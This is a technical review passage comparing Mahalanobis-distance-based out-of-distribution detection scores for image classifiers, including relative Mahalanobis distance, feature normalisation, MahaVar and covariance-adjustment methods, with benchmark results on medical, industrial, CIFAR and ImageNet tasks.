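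In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested medical images with artificial artefacts and found that the best layer for computing the Mahalanobis distance depended on the type of artefact.

### Food sorting with 7 to 324 classes

In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) reran both scores on the medical tasks. They left out the covariate-shifted sets and added "extreme" OOD sets unrelated to the task, such as natural photographs for the cell classifier. Averaged over near, far and extreme sets, AUROC fell from 78.14% with MD to 51.30% with RMD for cells, from 73.66% to 53.65% for surgery and from 98.73% to 83.66% for brain scans.

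If the near-OOD and far-OOD results matched the earlier ones, RMD's AUROC on the extreme sets for cells was about 41%, which means that photographs and surgical frames usually scored as more familiar than real cells. The rerun used the networks that Gutbrod and colleagues had released, so it confirms their results but doesn't show that other medical networks would behave the same way.

The same rerun also covers industrial images from *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), with a much wider range of class counts. The dataset has more than 3 million photographs of small objects falling through a sorting machine. The table shows the rerun's results on the four ICONIC-444 tasks and CIFAR-10. All five networks are ResNet-18s with 512 features, and each AUROC is again an average over the near, far and extreme sets.

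| Training data | Classes | Training images | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds | 7 | 9,400 | 97.00% | 93.11% |
| Wheat varieties | 12 | 83,200 | 98.64% | 85.55% |
| Seeds and kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 96.65% | 97.32% |
| Undamaged foods | 324 | 291,600 | 88.96% | 92.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 88.66% | 90.36% |

On the industrial tasks, MD did better with 7 and 12 classes and RMD did better with 29 and 324, as the explanation based on the number of classes predicts. A shortage of data might explain why RMD did worse on the cells, but it is unlikely to explain why RMD did worse on two of the industrial tasks, since even the almond task has about 18 training images per feature.

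But the number of classes cannot be the only factor. RMD could use at most 11 directions with 12 wheat varieties and at most 9 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, yet it lost 13 points on the wheat and gained nearly 2 on CIFAR-10. What the directions represent probably matters too. Wheat varieties differ in subtle details, which may be of little use for telling whether an object is wheat. Features that separate animals from vehicles are more likely to respond to other kinds of object.

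The better method also depended on the kind of novelty in the industrial images. *ICONIC-444* reports averages over all four tasks, three training runs and two architectures, the ResNet-18 and a small transformer. RMD scored slightly higher than MD on near-OOD images, which show other foods (82.96% against 82.33%). MD scored higher on far-OOD images, which show objects such as glass and stones (87.75% against 84.61%), and on unrelated photographs (92.19% against 89.60%).

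## Feature normalisation and other repairs since 2025

Dividing every feature vector by its length improves the MD score more than subtracting a background Gaussian does. Müller and Hein tested this change, which they call Mahalanobis++, on 44 ImageNet classifiers. It lowered MD's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, while RMD reached 41.8%. Normalising the features and then subtracting the background gave 38.9%, so on average the subtraction made the normalised score worse. The subtraction still helped detect near-OOD images with most networks trained only on ImageNet-1K.

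### Why short feature vectors look familiar

Normalisation divides each feature vector $z$ by its Euclidean norm $\lVert z\rVert$. The method then computes the class means and covariance matrix from the normalised training features, and normalises each new input's feature vector in the same way. It has no settings to tune.

In SwinV2-B, the lengths of feature vectors vary widely, both within classes and between them. If the features of a class were Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, their vectors would all have nearly the same length. Short vectors get low MD scores whether the image is familiar or foreign. To confirm this, Müller and Hein rescaled only the feature vectors of foreign images. Doubling the vectors made the detector flag every foreign image, and halving them made it accept every one. It also accepted a vector of zeros, which contains no information about the image.

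RMD should suffer less from this problem. As a simplified example, suppose a network has 1,024 features, the overall mean is zero, and every class mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 500 from it.

| Input | MD score | $\mathrm{MD}_0$ | RMD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical familiar image | about 1,024 | about 1,024 | about 0 |
| Vector of zeros | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The familiar image gets a high MD score because its features vary randomly around their class mean in all 1,024 dimensions. The vector of zeros has no such variation, so it looks more familiar than a real image. The background distance contains almost the same random variation, so subtracting it ranks the two inputs correctly.

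In real networks the class means differ in length, and the class with the shortest mean can give a short feature vector a low score under RMD as well as MD. This may be why, on most networks, both methods failed several of the unit tests that use blank and other artificial images. With SwinV2-B, normalisation reduced the number of tests that MD failed from ten to zero.

Normalisation also makes the classes' covariance matrices more alike. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over directions and classes. For SwinV2-B, it fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Both MD and RMD assume a shared covariance, so both could benefit. The identity $\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B$ also holds for normalised features, so RMD still ignores any common directions.

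### Results on 44 networks

The test sets were the five that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for ImageNet-1K. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the 44 networks.

| Score | All five sets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| RMD | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Normalised MD | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Normalised RMD | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |

Without normalisation, RMD had the lowest overall average of the 14 scores tested, just ahead of ViM, which combines the classifier's outputs with the size of the features' low-variance part. When the two normalised scores were included, normalised MD was best on 30 networks and normalised RMD on six.

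The subtraction and the normalisation seem to correct much of the same problem. On near-OOD images, the subtraction lowered FPR95 by 3.7 points without normalisation but raised it by 0.4 points with normalisation. RMD beat MD on 29 of the 44 networks before normalisation and on only eight afterwards. The count fell from 35 to 21 for near-OOD images and from 24 to two for far-OOD images.

On NINCO, the near-OOD set without images of known classes, the two normalised scores were practically tied. Normalised MD had an average FPR95 of 42.9% and normalised RMD 43.2%, and each was ahead on 22 networks.

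The averages hide large differences between networks and datasets. The next table shows FPR95 for two networks, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

| Network and score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, MD | 30.3% | 53.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, RMD | 28.1% | 54.6% | 33.2% | 11.7% | 2.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, normalised MD | 22.4% | 46.9% | 26.5% | 7.8% | 1.3% |
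| ConvNeXtV2-B, normalised RMD | 24.7% | 51.6% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 2.2% |
| SwinV2-B, MD | 58.2% | 81.4% | 41.5% | 23.2% | 3.5% |
| SwinV2-B, RMD | 48.2% | 74.0% | 39.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| SwinV2-B, normalised MD | 31.3% | 62.0% | 28.7% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| SwinV2-B, normalised RMD | 34.4% | 62.5% | 36.8% | 15.7% | 3.9% |

With ConvNeXtV2-B, the subtraction improved detection on NINCO but worsened it on all three far-OOD sets. With SwinV2-B, whose plain MD results were much worse, it improved detection on four sets and made no difference on the fifth. Normalised MD was the best of the four scores on every set for both networks.

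### Which networks still gain from the subtraction

The number of features does not predict whether RMD will help. Müller and Hein tested six versions of ViT-B/16, all with 768 features. The table shows their average FPR95 over the five test sets. "Augreg" is a training recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation.

| Version of ViT-B/16 | MD | RMD | Normalised MD | Normalised RMD |
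|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, augreg | 25.7% | 30.8% | 28.3% | 31.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, original recipe | 30.9% | 35.4% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| CLIP pre-training | 43.2% | 38.0% | 28.1% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet-21k, "miil" recipe | 47.1% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-1K only, augreg | 49.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-21k, augreg2 | 54.2% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 39.1% |

RMD hurt the two versions on which MD already worked well and helped the other four. The augreg and augreg2 versions started from the same pre-trained network and differ only in their fine-tuning. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet (85.1% compared with 84.5%), but its FPR95 with MD is more than twice as high.

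The pre-trained augreg version has feature vectors of nearly constant length, and its classes have similar covariances, with a deviation of only 0.05, so its features already fit MD's assumptions. Both the subtraction and the normalisation made detection worse. This may also explain why RMD lost its advantage with some of the fine-tuned transformers in 2021.

However, RMD does not always help when features fit poorly. The deviations were 0.23 for ConvNeXtV2-B and 0.21 for the pre-trained transformer EVA02-B, almost as high as SwinV2-B's 0.26. The subtraction lowered SwinV2-B's average FPR95 from 41.6% to 36.9%, but raised it by 0.9 percentage points for ConvNeXtV2-B and 0.7 for EVA02-B.

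A ResNet-50 had one of the largest losses, with overall FPR95 rising from 49.5% with MD to 62.5% with RMD. The entire increase came from far-OOD images, where FPR95 rose from 32.2% to 61.2%. On near-OOD images it fell from 75.5% to 64.6%. The subtraction discards at least half of this network's directions, which may contain much of the evidence for far-OOD images. But Zhang and colleagues had found that RMD detected the same three far-OOD sets better than MD with an older ResNet-50 that has the same number of features. The two networks were trained differently, so training must affect which directions contain the evidence.

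Adding normalisation to RMD made far-OOD detection with this ResNet-50 even worse, at 75.7%. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 showed the same pattern. Normalising before the subtraction improved the overall result on 39 of the 44 networks, but it is a poor choice for ordinary ResNets.

Pre-training is a better guide than the number of features, at least for near-OOD images. The table splits the near-OOD averages by whether a network was trained on ImageNet-1K alone or also on a larger dataset.

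| Training data | Networks | MD | RMD | Normalised MD | Normalised RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | 18 | 71.9% | 65.7% | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| Larger collections as well | 26 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 49.3% |

After normalisation, the subtraction still helped 16 of the 18 networks in the first group, but only five of the 26 in the second. A network trained on many more categories may distinguish objects along directions in which the 1,000 ImageNet classes hardly differ. RMD gives such directions little weight, so it would miss those distinctions. Müller and Hein did not test this explanation. Many of the 44 networks are also variants of one another, so the counts overstate the independent evidence.

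The networks with larger pre-training were also much better detectors under all four scores. The lowest average FPR95 in the comparison was 17.7%, for normalised MD with EVA02-L, a large transformer pre-trained on 38 million images. Normalised RMD reached 20.4% with the same network. Subtracting the background Gaussian therefore has little benefit on ImageNet for someone who can choose the network.

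### Smaller datasets and contrastive training

On CIFAR, normalisation helped MD but not RMD. For eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered MD's average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% and left RMD's at 56.5%. For five networks trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered MD's average from 33.8% to 24.5% but raised RMD's from 33.9% to 35.0%.

With ten classes, RMD depends on at most nine directions. If normalisation mainly improves the evidence in the other directions, RMD cannot benefit from that improvement. This explanation would fit these results, though Müller and Hein did not break the scores down by direction.

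Subtracting the background and normalising the features can fix the same failure, most clearly in networks with contrastive training, which compares the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths, so the lengths can vary freely. For a contrastively trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, MD reached an AUROC of 59.0%. Subtracting the background raised it to 94.5%, normalising the features to 96.8%, and doing both to 94.3%.

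### Using the distances to all classes

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, build on normalised MD by adding information from the other classes. A familiar input usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so its distances to the class means vary a lot. A foreign input tends to have more even distances. In the convention that higher scores mean less familiar, their score is

$$\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathrm{MD}_k(z)\big],$$

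where $\mathrm{Var}_k$ is the variance over the $K$ classes and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Suppose there are four classes and $\alpha=0.05$. A familiar input has distances 10, 90, 90 and 90, and a foreign one has 10, 40, 40 and 40. Both are equally close to their nearest class, so MD cannot separate them. The variances of their distances are 1,200 and about 169. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the variance from the smallest distance gives scores of −50 and about 1.6, respectively.

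Kim and Yoon explain the difference in variance with neural collapse, a pattern in which long training draws each class's features towards its mean and spaces the class means evenly. In the ideal case, with normalised features, class means centred on zero and ordinary straight-line distances, the variance of the squared distances is

$$\mathrm{Var}_k=\frac{4R^2\rho}{K-1}.$$

Here $R$ is the length of the class means, and $\rho$ is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the space those means span. Because every feature vector has length one, a vector that points partly out of this space has less of its length inside it, which lowers its variance and raises its score. The variance term can therefore detect some deviations that RMD ignores.

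The method can work this way only if there are directions outside that space. On ImageNet, it raised average AUROC by 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 and a Swin-B, but by only 0.3 for a ViT-B, which has fewer features than ImageNet has classes. Average FPR95 across the three networks was 44.7%, down from 47.4% with normalised MD.

MahaVar doesn't use a background Gaussian, but its variance term could be added to the RMD score. $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the same for every class, so subtracting it doesn't change the variance across classes. Kim and Yoon did not try this combination or include RMD among their baselines.

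Their results are still comparable with the RMD results of Zhang and colleagues, who used the same test sets. The two groups' plain MD results agree to within half a point of AUROC for the two ImageNet networks, which suggests that the networks are the same. On CIFAR they differ by up to 2.3 points, so small gaps there are weak evidence that one method is better. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

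| Training data, network | RMD | Normalised MD | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.8% / 92.2% | 88.7% / 91.9% | 89.2% / 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2% / 82.9% | 79.9% / 84.2% | 80.0% / 85.7% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 77.0% / 86.4% | 74.7% / 95.3% | 76.6% / 96.0% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 80.1% / 92.6% | 79.9% / 93.3% | 80.3% / 93.5% |

On near-OOD images, RMD without normalisation was at least as good as normalised MD in all four settings, and only MahaVar with the ViT did better than RMD. On far-OOD images, the newer scores outperformed RMD in three settings, by a wide margin with the ResNet-50. In these standard tests, they therefore improve on RMD mostly outside the near-OOD task that Ren and colleagues designed RMD for.

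Unlike RMD, MahaVar also needs example OOD images to choose $\alpha$. A version that divides the variance by the nearest distance has no $\alpha$, and with the ResNet-50 its average AUROC was 88.4%, against 88.2% for the tuned score. The variance term can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as training data, it raised the FPR95 on house numbers from 60.2% to 83.9%.

### Changing the covariance matrix

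Two other methods replace the background Gaussian with a change to the within-class covariance matrix. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, adjust the matrix separately for each input. They were concerned that unusual training images inflate the covariance in some directions, which hides out-of-distribution inputs that deviate in the same directions.

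Their method first normalises the features. It then takes the part of the input's feature vector that lies in the directions of lowest variance, which we write as $z_r$, and replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma-z_rz_r^\top$. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean under the new matrix. A standard formula for the inverse of such a matrix gives the squared distance to class $k$ as

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\frac{\big((z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_r\big)^2}{p-1},\qquad p=z_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_r .$$

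Guo and colleagues argue that $p$ is much larger than 1 in practice. In that case the adjustment lowers the distance, although they describe it as making the score more sensitive in the adjusted directions. If the class means have no component in the low-variance directions, the adjustment subtracts $p^2/(p-1)$. For $p=500$ this is about 501, while those directions contribute 500 to the MD score. The adjustment therefore cancels almost all of that contribution, much as RMD cancels the common directions.

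The cancellation is only approximate when the class means differ along the low-variance directions, because the subtracted term then depends on the class. Some evidence can remain there if the input's deviation points in a different direction from the class means. Guo and colleagues tested the method on two networks for CIFAR and five for ImageNet, and in most cases it did better than the existing methods they compared it with.

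*ReMaD* changes the matrix once, for all inputs, by dropping the directions with the least within-class variance. It is designed for large pre-trained networks applied to new tasks without fine-tuning, where many features may be irrelevant and have almost no variance.

The method uses a fixed rule, which needs no OOD examples, to set how many directions to keep. Normally, it keeps the leading directions that together hold 99% of the within-class variance. It keeps only enough for 95% if the variance declines slowly, meaning that the last direction needed to reach 95% still has more than 1% of the variance of the first.

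The tests covered three CLIP-type networks and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the tumour cells from the medical benchmark. *ReMaD* beat both plain MD and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. Unlike RMD, it is not limited to $K-1$ directions, which could help when there are only three classes of cells. It would still lose evidence in networks where foreign inputs stand out mainly along low-variance directions, as Janiak and colleagues found for one vision transformer.

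The comparison did not include RMD. In the 2021 experiment with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, RMD did slightly better than the best cut-off, but that network had been trained on CIFAR-100. The ranking could differ for the pre-trained networks that *ReMaD* is meant for.
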